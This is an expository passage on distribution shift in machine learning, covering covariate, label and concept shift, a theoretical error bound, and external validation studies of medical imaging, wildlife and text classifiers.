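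Importance weighting fails for inputs that never occurred in the training setting. Their p_S(x) is zero, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no old test items to apply it to. Suppose 30% of the new clinic's images come from a type of camera that the old clinic never used, and the network's error on the other 70% is still 3.8%. That 70% adds 2.7 percentage points to the total error. The new camera's images could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the total could be anywhere from 2.7% to 32.7%, and more old data would not narrow the range. Inputs that were very rare in the training setting cause a milder problem. If one old test image in 1,000 had come from the new camera, that image would have a weight of 300.

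The method also gives wrong answers if p(y | x) has changed without anyone noticing. If the new clinic uses its old camera mainly for patients with advanced diabetes, a blurred image there is more likely to show disease than one at the first clinic. The network's error on blurred images may then differ from 20%, and weighting the old errors does not correct for that.

### Different class shares

In a label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the meaning of a positive answer changes. The positive predictive value is the share of items the network calls positive that really are positive. With a true share of positives *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, it is

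p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The best radar network of Sigillito and colleagues accepts every good echo (*s* = 100%) and one in nine bad ones (*f* = 11.1%). When 82% of the echoes are good, as in its test set, the predictive value is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.111) = 97.6%. When 10% are good, it falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111) = 50%, so half the echoes the network passes to the physicists are bad. When 1% are good, it is about 8%.

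The total error changes much less, rising from 2% to 10% as the share of good echoes falls from 82% to 10%. A pure label shift can't raise the total error above the error rate in the worst class, here 11.1% for bad echoes, because the total is an average of the class error rates. Someone who watches only the total could miss a shift that makes half of the positive answers wrong.

These calculations assume that each class looks the same as before, which is doubtful for a class as varied as the bad echoes. Suppose the network recognises 70% of the bad echoes caused by interference from other transmitters and 95% of the rest. If interference causes a quarter of the bad echoes, the specificity is about 89%. If a new transmitter nearby raises that share to a half, the specificity falls to 82.5%. The share of good echoes has also fallen, so the change looks like a label shift, but the old specificity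 no longer applies.

### Class shares and noise in a controlled experiment

Khorasani and colleagues used their artificial pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals to compare the effects of class shares and noise. They changed the training data and tested every network on the same 2,000 unaltered pictures. Each training set had 5,000 pictures, a fifth of which were held back for validation. Some sets had unequal shares of the three classes, up to 70%, 20% and 10%. In others, the researchers added random noise to every pixel. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The results are averages of three runs with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

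| Training set | Accuracy on validation pictures from the same set | Accuracy on the unaltered test set |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, no noise | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Classes 70/20/10, no noise | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Equal classes, noise 0.05 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Equal classes, noise 0.10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Equal classes, noise 0.15 | 98.0% | 76.9% |

Unequal classes lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, while the strongest noise lowered it by almost 21. The second figure is rough because accuracy across the three runs had a standard deviation of 13 points. The validation scores hardly changed in any row. Researchers who trained on noisy images and ran only an internal test would have expected 98% accuracy but got 77% on clean images.

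Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters more than its size, but their experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to. In the main text, they describe the noise and the unequal classes as comparable in size, measured by a divergence between the old and new distributions. But according to their appendix, they calculated that divergence from the class shares alone, so it is almost zero for the noisy sets with equal classes. Without a common scale, there is no way to tell whether noise of 0.15 is a bigger or smaller change than a 70/20/10 split.

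The three classes also barely overlap. The best possible classifier would misclassify only 0.23% of the pictures, so the class shares could affect few ambiguous inputs. With overlapping classes, such as early disease and healthy tissue, unequal shares would probably raise the error rate more. Because the researchers altered the training data, they measured how well a network trained on noisy pictures handles clean ones. In most projects, a network trained on clean data is later used on noisy data, and the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller.

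### A different label for the same input

A concept shift can raise the error even if every input stays the same. Suppose a network disagrees with an expert on 4% of items in a task with two classes, and a new definition then reverses the correct label for 10% of all items. A perfect copy of the expert's old labels would be wrong on 10%. The network's error would be between 6% and 14%, depending on how many of its old errors the new definition makes correct. If the reversals are independent of the network's old errors, its error is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.2%. Importance weighting has no effect here because the mix of inputs has not changed, so every weight is 1.

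Definitions in medicine can change abruptly. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. In one of every six diagnostic categories, the recorded frequency of the diagnosis immediately changed by more than 20%, although the patients' health had not suddenly changed. A network that predicts ICD-9 categories would be tested against different labels after the switch, even if its inputs were identical.

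Payment rules can have a similar effect. Finlayson's team also cite a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and after new billing codes were introduced. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell, most likely because doctors began to record the diagnosis for patients who were less ill. Someone who looked only at the frequency of sepsis would take this for a label shift. If they corrected only for the higher frequency, they would wrongly assume that the typical sepsis patient was the same as before.

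The meaning of an input can also change. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein from damaged heart muscle, were rarely positive except after a heart attack. Finlayson and colleagues note that newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions. A result of "troponin detected" therefore now indicates a lower chance of a heart attack, although the definition of a heart attack is the same. A network that receives only the word "detected" cannot adjust for this, but one that also receives the type of test could learn the difference.

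### Heart sounds in adults and children

These shifts can be hard to tell apart. For example, in *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026) trained networks on 3,240 recordings from the PhysioNet 2016 collection, mostly of adults in clinics. They removed duplicate recordings and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They then applied their two best networks, unchanged, to 3,007 recordings from CirCor 2022, made during mass screening of children. The results for one of them, VGG16, were as follows.

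| Training and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on PhysioNet | 0.97 | 73% | 97% |
| Trained on PhysioNet, tested on CirCor | 0.54 | 94% | 7% |
| Trained and tested on CirCor | 0.76 | 32% | 98% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a network that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Both networks scored 0.508 on the children's recordings. They labeled more than 90% of the recordings abnormal, and only about a quarter of their labels were correct. Labeling every recording normal would have been correct 79.5% of the time.

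The two collections define a positive differently. In PhysioNet, "abnormal" means that the patient has a confirmed diagnosis, such as a valve defect or coronary artery disease. The CirCor labels available to the researchers record whether a listener could hear a murmur. Many healthy children have murmurs, and coronary artery disease does not always cause one, so the same recording could be positive under one definition and negative under the other.

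Al Tawil and colleagues regard the difference in definitions as the more fundamental cause, but acknowledge that they can't separate it from the change in patients and recording conditions. Their results suggest that the change in inputs was important too. A network's answers depend on the recordings, not on the labels later used to score them. A different definition can make those answers wrong, but it can't make a network classify 90% of recordings as abnormal when only about 20% of its training recordings were. Something about the children's recordings must have caused that, perhaps their faster heartbeats or the background noise.

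A change in class shares does not explain the networks' failure, since positives made up 20.5% of both collections. Comparing the class shares alone would therefore have revealed no shift. Ianatchkova warns that such a match can be a coincidence, because a difference in how common a disease is can cancel out a difference in how people label it. A better threshold would not have helped either, since an AUC near 0.5 means that the networks ranked the recordings little better than chance.

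Training on the children's recordings raised the AUC only to 0.76, so the new task was harder for this kind of network even with the right labels. To find out how much of the loss came from the definitions, cardiologists would have to diagnose a sample of the children by PhysioNet's standard and compare the unchanged networks' outputs with those diagnoses.

### Radar rules at lower latitudes

With radars like the one at Goose Bay, the definition of each class stayed the same but the inputs became ambiguous. Operators need to distinguish ionospheric echoes from ground echoes. The traditional rule classifies an echo as ground if whatever scattered the signal was moving slowly and the spectral width, which reflects how much that speed varies, is small.

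*Machine learning guided by ray-tracing for mid-latitude SuperDARN backscatter classification* (Kunduri, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that a rule classifying slow, narrow echoes as ground scatter works well at high latitudes, where ionospheric echoes usually show speeds of hundreds of metres per second and ground echoes a few tens. At middle latitudes, both kinds are slow and narrow, and the rule classifies much of the ionospheric scatter as ground. The definition of an ionospheric echo hasn't changed, but a slow, narrow echo is now much more likely to be one, so p(y | x) has changed for a classifier that receives only speed and width. A classifier with more information, such as the angle at which the signal arrived, might still tell the two apart. Whether a change of setting is a covariate shift or something worse therefore depends partly on which measurements the classifier receives.

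Kunduri and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated echoes, whose correct class was known without an expert because a program had traced the path of the radio waves. They then grouped the network's outputs together with the measured speeds and widths. The new method more than doubled the amount of scatter identified as coming from the ionosphere's upper layer. This increase fits the known fault of the old rule, but it doesn't show how many of the classifications were correct.

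To address this problem, Berngardt and Lavygin trained their 2025 classifier on data from a wider range of locations. Its twelve radars lie between 43° latitude and the South Pole, so a new radar is less likely to produce inputs unlike the training data. The researchers tested which inputs mattered by shuffling the values of one at a time and measuring how much worse the classifier became. The most important were the shape of the later part of the signal's path and the height at which the signal scattered. Spectral width, which makes up half of the traditional rule, was among the least important.

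But the path and the height come from a simulation, so their accuracy depends on the radar's calibration and the model of the ionosphere. Berngardt and Lavygin think this explains why the simple rule remains in wide use at high latitudes. The classes also depended on the training period. Only 12 to 14 of the 37 classes matched clearly between models trained on years of low solar activity, years of high activity and both together. The labels came from a clustering program, so the study doesn't show how often an expert would agree with the classifier at any of the twelve sites.

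### A limit on the error in a new setting

If nobody knows which kind of shift has occurred, is there any guarantee about the error? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known answer, an upper limit on the error of a classifier *h* in the target setting T, given its behaviour in the training setting S:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

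- ε_S(h) is the error in the training setting, which an ordinary internal test estimates.
- d(S, T) measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers of the same type as *h* and find how often they disagree with each other in each setting. Half of *d* is the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair can produce. *Adaptation Across Extreme Variations using Unlabeled Domain Bridges* (2019) writes this out as a formula, without the factor of 2 that the ½ cancels.
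- λ is the smallest combined error that a single classifier of this type can achieve in the two settings. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the classifier that achieves it the ideal joint hypothesis. Call it *g*, so that λ = ε_S(g) + ε_T(g).

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. In the target setting, *h* can be wrong only where *g* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(g) plus their disagreement in T.
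2. By the definition of *d*, their disagreement in T is at most their disagreement in S plus ½ d.
3. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g).
4. Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d + ε_S(g) + ε_T(g), and the last two terms are λ.

The distance *d* can be estimated from unlabelled samples of inputs from the two settings, as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) describes the usual approximation, which is to train a classifier to tell which setting an input came from. If the classifier's error on new inputs is ε, the estimate of *d* is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

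In the example of the two eye clinics, the best such classifier would assign blurred images to the new clinic and clear ones to the old. With equal numbers of images from each clinic, it would be wrong on 10% of those from the old clinic and 40% of those from the new, an average of 25%. The distance is then 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the limit on the error at the new clinic is 3.8% + 50% + λ. The true error was 12.8%, so the limit holds but is too loose to predict the error. It does show what has to be small for a network to be safe in a new setting.

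The last term, λ, is difficult because it cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. For example, two hospitals' X-rays might be statistically identical, except that the second hospital has adopted a new definition that reverses the label on 10% of them. The distance *d* is then zero, and the internal test result is unchanged. But every classifier is wrong about each of those X-rays at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%. If the second hospital had kept the old definition, λ could be close to zero. Its unlabelled X-rays would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which definition it uses, however many there were.

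*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an analysis of how to estimate λ once some labels from the target setting are available. Even then, according to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), calculating λ exactly is usually impractical for the types of classifier that people use. That paper replaces λ with a term for the distance between the correct labelling rules in the two settings, which makes it clearer that both the inputs and the rules must be similar.

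Developers often train a network to produce features that look alike in both settings. This reduces *d*, but it can raise λ, which they often assume is tiny. Suppose 82% of echoes are good at one radar and 10% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them will call the same share of echoes good at both. Whatever that share is, the two error rates add up to at least 72%. If it is 82%, for example, the classifier is wrong on at least 72% of the echoes at the second radar. Matching the features has reduced *d* to zero and raised λ to at least 0.72. *Joint Contrastive Learning* cites measurements of the same effect in a real network, where the best joint error was much higher with features trained to match than with those of an ordinary pretrained network.

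## How much accuracy is lost in new settings

Theory gives only a loose limit on a network's error in a new setting, so the best guide to the likely loss of accuracy is how networks have performed when tried elsewhere. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, has an unusually long record of such trials. Graders assign photographs of the back of the eye one of five grades: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe, or proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow and can cause blindness. Screening programmes refer patients to an eye doctor if their grade reaches a threshold, which varies between programmes.

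### From a test set to the clinic

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by a panel of ophthalmologists. On two test sets, it found more than 96% of the referable cases, with a specificity above 93%. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes these figures as close to or better than those of individual ophthalmologists. The AUC on one of the test sets was 0.991, according to an overview in Retinal Physician. That set came from EyePACS, an American screening network that had also supplied training photographs, so testing on it was close to an internal test.

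Later results were good but lower. A network that Ting and colleagues tested on nearly 72,000 images from Singapore and ten other groups of patients had an AUC of 0.936 for referable disease. The first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, in 2018, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 primary care patients. These studies used different networks, patients and definitions, so they do not show how much accuracy any one network lost. Running several systems on the same photographs at least lets researchers compare them.

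### Seven systems and 23,724 veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 American veterans. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five submitted seven systems in total, each of which had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Each company supplied locked software on a computer that stayed offline, so nobody could adjust it during the test. The photographs came from routine screening in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the researchers kept the poor-quality ones. For each visit, a system had to decide whether the patient needed an eye examination.

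Measured against the routine human grades, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. These figures are lower than the 96% and 93% of 2016, but the two studies counted different things as positive. The veterans' programme refers patients with any retinopathy, and one tiny bulge in a blood vessel is enough for a grade of "mild". It also refers patients whose photographs nobody can grade. According to the published counts, of the 8,465 visits that should have led to a referral, 46% had ungradable photographs, 39% showed mild retinopathy, and 15% showed something worse. A system that found every case of retinopathy but never flagged an ungradable photograph would have had a sensitivity of 54%. The low scores could therefore come largely from bad photographs and mild disease.

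Lee and colleagues had three ophthalmologists regrade 735 visits without seeing the original grades, and a specialist settled disagreements. Against this better reference standard, the routine graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Six of the seven systems were significantly worse than the graders on at least one of the two measures. Two of those six found more of the positives than the graders did, 92.7%, but raised more false alarms.

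The results for serious disease matter more to patients. When the photographs were gradable, the routine graders missed no case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three systems did about as well, and three others did significantly worse. The weakest system missed 11 of the 43 proliferative cases (25.6%). With so few cases, the true share could be from 15% to 40% (95% Wilson interval), but even 15% would be alarming for a disease that can blind people.

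Lee and colleagues name the five companies but don't say which company made which system, so readers can't look up how each system scored in its developer's own tests. The study shows how much approved systems can differ in a new setting, but not how much accuracy each one lost.

### Seattle and Atlanta

The two hospitals used the same type of camera, but Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils with eye drops and Seattle usually did not. Atlanta also trained its photographers extensively and had them retake poor pictures. Graders could not grade 16.2% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta.

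Lee and colleagues report that the systems did better overall in Atlanta. When a system cleared a patient there, it was right 91% to 98% of the time, compared with 78% to 91% in Seattle. But when it referred a patient, it was right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy of referrals in Atlanta partly to retinopathy being less common there, affecting 14.8% of the Atlanta group and 29.9% of the Seattle group.

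Those two percentages include the ungradable photographs. Without them, graders recorded retinopathy at 12.3% of visits in Atlanta and 13.7% in Seattle, so the disease was about equally common. The cities differed mainly in the number of bad photographs, which the study counted as positives. Predictive values depend on the share of positives, whether those are diseased eyes or bad photographs. A system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% in both cities would have been correct for about 96% of the patients it cleared in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle. Among the patients it referred, it would have been correct for about 36% in Atlanta and 58% in Seattle. All four numbers fall within the ranges that Lee and colleagues observed. The predictive values are therefore weak evidence that the systems recognised disease better in Atlanta.

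Better photographs may still have helped. The patients also differed. Nearly half of those in Atlanta were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle, and the pigment at the back of the eye affects how a photograph looks. With only two cities, nobody can separate the effect of the photographs' quality from that of the patients' differences.

### Southern India and London

Google's system did much better in routine use at Aravind Eye Hospital. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 1% of the patients it had screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. American ophthalmologists graded the photographs and settled their disagreements. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate,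 so those patients still went to the clinic.

This evidence is better than most because it comes from a sample of real use over four and a half years. But the percentages cover only the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs and exclude another 596 (13% of the sample) whose photographs could not be graded. The study of veterans counted such patients as positives that a system could miss. Severe disease was rare (3.7%), so even with a specificity of 96.4%, only half of the patients whom the system placed in the severe group belonged there.

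The largest comparison comes from the English National Health Service (NHS). *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, November 2025) tested eight commercial systems on photographs from North East London. The photographs came from 201,438 screening visits, according to Retinal Physician. The reference standard was the final grade after up to three people had looked at the photographs.

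The systems found between 83.7% and 98.7% of the referable cases. For proliferative disease, they found between 95.8% and 99.5%, while first-round human graders found 96.4%. The human figure may be slightly too high, because the first grader's opinion contributes to the final grade. The collection had 1,978 visits with proliferative disease, so the least sensitive system missed about 83 of them and the most sensitive about 10. Estimates from this many cases are far more reliable than those from the 43 in the American study.

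The systems differed much more in their false alarms. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the best system flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. In the NHS programme, people would still grade every photograph that a system flags, so false alarms would add to the graders' work rather than send healthy patients to hospital. If used for the 2.2 million people screened in England each year, the best system would remove 77% of the visits from their workload and the worst only 26%.

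Sensitivity for serious disease was similar across age groups, sexes and ethnic groups, typically within two percentage points for a given system, but false-positive rates varied more. Eyes On Eyecare, a news site for eye specialists, reports that one system's rate could differ by as much as 44 points between groups of patients, and that the systems did worse on the oldest patients, probably because their photographs were poorer. The same software could therefore save far less work at a hospital with many elderly patients than it does on average.

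### A low-cost camera in northern India

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on 250 patients near Chandigarh. An optometrist photographed the patients with an inexpensive camera and without eye drops. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. One system reported retinopathy in 446 of 500 eyes, while the human grader found it in 133. A fourth system, which had FDA approval, was withdrawn from the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

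The team chose the system with the best overall result, which had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. The company spent four months improving it before the team installed it at a health centre in Punjab. The article reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% there, but these two figures seem to be swapped. The system reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders in 189, so it can't have found 99.6% of the diseased ones. Switching the two figures gives almost exactly 124 eyes. If so, the system still missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. It did better on the cases that needed a referral, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 98%.

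The graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, often because of a cataract, but the system accepted nearly all of those 50. Agreement between the system and the graders on retinopathy was no better than chance in the first month and reached a kappa of 0.71 in the last. The network did not change during that time, and Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the optometrist taking better pictures with practice.

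### Why some systems held up

| Test | What counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan's test sets, 2016 | Referable retinopathy | over 96% | over 93% |
| Veterans, seven systems (Lee and colleagues) | Any retinopathy, or ungradable | 51–86% | 60–84% |
| Southern India, one system (Brant and colleagues) | Severe or proliferative, gradable photographs only | 97% | 96% |
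| London, eight systems (Rudnicka and colleagues) | Referable retinopathy | 84–99% | 39–96% in patients without retinopathy |
| Chandigarh, three systems (Duggal and colleagues) | Any retinopathy | 60–80% | 14–96% |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from what counted as a positive. Severe retinopathy leaves large, obvious marks, while mild retinopathy may show only a single dot. In London, the lowest sensitivity among the same eight systems was 95.8% for proliferative disease and 83.7% for all referable disease. The two tests that counted mild retinopathy as positive have the two lowest ranges in the table.

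Photograph quality explains some of the remaining difference in accuracy. The English programme routinely dilates pupils, and the Indian study with high scores excluded ungradable photographs from its calculation. In Thailand, according to Retinal Physician, a network matched retina specialists in live screening, but its quality check rejected 8% to 39% of the images, depending on the site. A network that rejects poor photographs can stay accurate in a new setting but leave a large share of the images ungraded.

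The system probably also did better at Aravind because the hospital's patients and cameras were not entirely new to the developers. Aravind had supplied some of the training photographs for Google's 2016 network. A test at a hospital that had no part in the training would better show how accurate the system is in new settings.

Finally, any system can achieve high sensitivity by flagging most patients. At least one of the London systems flagged 74% of all visits. This may be acceptable in a programme where people check every flagged photograph, but it would not be in a village clinic that sends every flagged patient on a day's journey to an eye hospital.

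A good result for one system is also weak evidence that another will do well. On identical photographs, the London systems differed by 15 percentage points in sensitivity and 57 in false-alarm rate. Retinal Physician mentions a pooled analysis of 82 studies, covering 25 retinopathy systems in 28 countries, whose combined estimates suggest robust performance overall, but a hospital buys a single system, whose accuracy may be far from those estimates.

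### The record in radiology

Retinopathy is a favourable case because many people have tested the systems independently. Two reviews collected external tests across radiology, where networks read X-rays, scans and ultrasound images.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies that tested a total of 86 networks on both internal and external data. On measures that run from 0 to 1, such as the AUC:

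- 70 networks (81%) did at least slightly worse on the external data.
- 42 (49%) lost 0.05 or more.
- 21 (24%) lost 0.10 or more.

If none of the networks had really lost accuracy, about half would still do worse on the second test by chance. Seventy of the 86 did worse, which is far more than half. Some of the small losses may still have nothing to do with the new setting. Developers tend to publish the version with the best internal score, and because that score is partly luck, the same version will tend to score lower on the next test. This is a less plausible explanation for losses of 0.10 or more.

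Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The loss exceeded 10% in 17 of the 77 (22%). That share is close to the 24% in the other review, but the two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies, so they are not independent. The 6% average also combines different measures of performance, which fall at different rates when the data change.

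An average loss of 6% is therefore a poor forecast for a single network. The typical loss is small, but roughly one network in four or five loses a lot, and nobody knows in advance which one. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger loss and found none. With only 86 networks, they could have missed a moderate effect, but their result gives no reason to think that any visible feature of a study guarantees its network will stay accurate in a new setting.

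Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report a large loss of accuracy in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*. They took three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested them on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes screening software. The networks classified the edge of a lump as smooth, blurred or spiky, which radiologists use to judge whether the lump is likely to be cancer. iCAD's labels recorded only whether the edge was spiky.

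| Network | AUC for the edge, Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL, which compares a lump with stored examples | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| ProtoPNet, an earlier network of the same kind | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| VGG16, an ordinary image network | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All three networks lost about the same amount of accuracy, so their design mattered little. IAIA-BL was trained to base its predictions on the lump and ignore the surrounding tissue. It still did so at both new sites, but its accuracy fell anyway.

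The average loss for predicting whether the lump was malignant was smaller, at 0.12, and the labels may explain why. A biopsy decides whether a lump is malignant, and its result should mean the same at every hospital, whereas the type of edge is a matter of judgement. One radiologist labelled all the training images at Duke, and other people labelled the images from Emory and iCAD, so some of the apparent loss for edge type could be disagreement between radiologists. The heart-sound study had a similar problem, because its two collections defined a positive differently. The Duke test set was also small, with 78 images from 49 patients, and the confidence intervals for malignancy overlapped at all sites.

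### The tests that nobody published

Reviews can only include tests that researchers ran and published. In *Exploring Model Generalizability*, a commentary on the review by Yu and colleagues, Gao points out that the review's 83 studies came from a pool of 6,018 papers, so only 1.4% had external data. The networks in the other papers may be worse. A team that gets a poor result at a second hospital may leave that test out of the article or never publish. Kelly and colleagues suspected something similar because nearly all the published scores were high, on both internal and external data.

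Selective publication could make large losses look considerably rarer than they are. If researchers published every external test with a loss below 0.10 but only half of those with a larger loss, the 21 large losses that Yu and colleagues counted would be half of the actual 42. The true share would then be 42 out of 107 tests, or 39% instead of 24%.

Companies also choose whether to take part in comparisons. Five of 23 agreed to join the study of veterans, and eight of 25 agreed in London. The companies most confident in their products were presumably the most willing, so the average system on the market may do worse than those tested. In Chandigarh, the system with low specificity is missing from the published comparison.

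Publication can also exaggerate the loss. A network that fails at a nearby hospital makes a more interesting article than one that works as expected, especially now that many researchers study distribution shift for its own sake. These researchers often pick a target setting because it is very different from the training setting, such as smartphone pictures for a network trained on images from specialist equipment. Leakage also exaggerates the loss, because it inflates the internal score and makes the drop to the external score look like an effect of the new setting. If a network scores 95% internally only because the same patients appear in the training and test sets, and 88% elsewhere, its real internal accuracy may also be 88%.

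It is hard to say which bias is stronger, but for networks that developers present as finished products, the pressure to hide poor results is probably greater, so the reviews are more likely to understate the loss than overstate it. Random samples of routine use, like the one from Aravind, avoid most of these problems because the researchers choose the set of patients before they know the result.

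### One network, two very different losses

The size of a loss also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort skin lesions into four classes: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and less dangerous cancer), ordinary moles, and harmless keratoses. They drew on collections of 11,259 images, most taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. They then tested the network on 1,376 smartphone pictures from Brazil and averaged the results over five training runs.

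| Measure | Source collections | Smartphone pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over the classes | 0.926 | 0.880 | −0.046 |
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 66.0% | −16.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 74.3% | 54.9% | −19.4 points |

The first row alone suggests that the network transferred fairly well, and the last alone suggests that it is unusable. Both rows are correct, but they report different metrics. AUC measures only whether the network ranks items in the right order, while F1 depends on the class the network finally chooses and on how common each class is.

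A network can still rank cases correctly in a new setting but classify them wrongly. In an invented example, three melanomas get outputs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and three moles get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, every answer is right. A new camera then halves all the outputs, giving the melanomas 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 and the moles 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Every melanoma still ranks above every mole, so the AUC is still 1, but the network now misses all three melanomas because their outputs are below the threshold.

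Something similar happened to the real melanomas. The AUC for this class was 0.862 on the source images and 0.863 on the smartphone pictures, while its F1 score fell from 58% to 27%. Two changes combined to produce this:

1. Melanomas made up 14.4% of the source collections but only 3.8% of the smartphone pictures. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 66.7% and 90.2%, the share of melanoma diagnoses that were correct would have dropped from 52% to 21% for this reason alone, and F1 would have fallen to about 32%.
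2. The network also called fewer lesions melanoma. Its sensitivity fell to 41% and its specificity rose to 94%, as if someone had raised the threshold. It classified 43% of the melanomas as ordinary moles. This took F1 down to 27%.

The second change accounts for only five points of the lost F1, but it is the more dangerous one because a doctor who relied on the network would have missed 59% of the melanomas instead of 33%.

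The share of basal cell carcinoma, by contrast, rose from 5% to 61%, which made a positive answer much more likely to be right. Its F1 score hardly changed (76% and 77%), even though the network's sensitivity dropped from 79% to 65%. So F1 can exaggerate a loss for a class that becomes rare and conceal one for a class that becomes common.

Shakir and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from differences in class proportions by repeatedly drawing 52 images of each class from both collections. With equal classes, macro-F1 was 76.6% on the source images and 61.7% on the smartphone pictures. The gap shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so class proportions accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. The rest can't be attributed to smartphones alone, because the patients and the country also changed, and the keratosis class covered a broader group of lesions in the largest source collection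 than in the Brazilian one.

The network also left more of the work to experts in the new setting. A confidence threshold chosen on the source data accepted 35% of the source images, with an accuracy of 98%. On the smartphone pictures, it accepted only 7%, with an accuracy of 86%. A rule that combined several signs of uncertainty accepted 12%, with an accuracy of 93%. Under either rule, specialists would have had to review at least 88% of patients, and the accepted answers were less reliable than expected from the source data.

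### Wildlife cameras

With wildlife cameras, the size of the loss again depends on the measure used. WILDS, a public set of tests for distribution shift published in 2021, includes the task of naming the species in pictures from these cameras. Each camera has its own background, light and viewing angle, and an animal that is common at one spot may never appear at another. In the published results, ordinary networks trained on pictures from 243 cameras had an accuracy of about 76% on new pictures from the same cameras and 72% on pictures from 48 others. Macro-F1 fell from 47% to 31%.

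Most pictures belong to a few frequent classes, including the empty frame, and the networks still classified these fairly well. The loss was concentrated in the rare species, which count far more toward macro-F1 than toward accuracy. A four-point loss in accuracy may be tolerable for a project that wants to discard empty pictures, but one looking for a rare cat can expect a loss closer to the drop in macro-F1. The 2017 Serengeti study could not reveal this loss because its training and test pictures came from the same project.

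### Language models that grade unfamiliar text

With text, people can change the setting without noticing. A language model accepts a passage on any topic, in almost any language, and returns a label in the same format as before, so its output doesn't show that the material is new. But the experts have checked its accuracy only on the kind of text they labelled.

In the comparison by Tseng's team, agreement with the specialists was highest on contract clauses and lowest on passages from court decisions. A law firm that validated a model on contracts and then used it on judgments, on the grounds that both are legal texts, could have misclassified more than half of the passages. The difference does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, because the two collections also had different sets of classes, and passages from judgments may be harder to classify.

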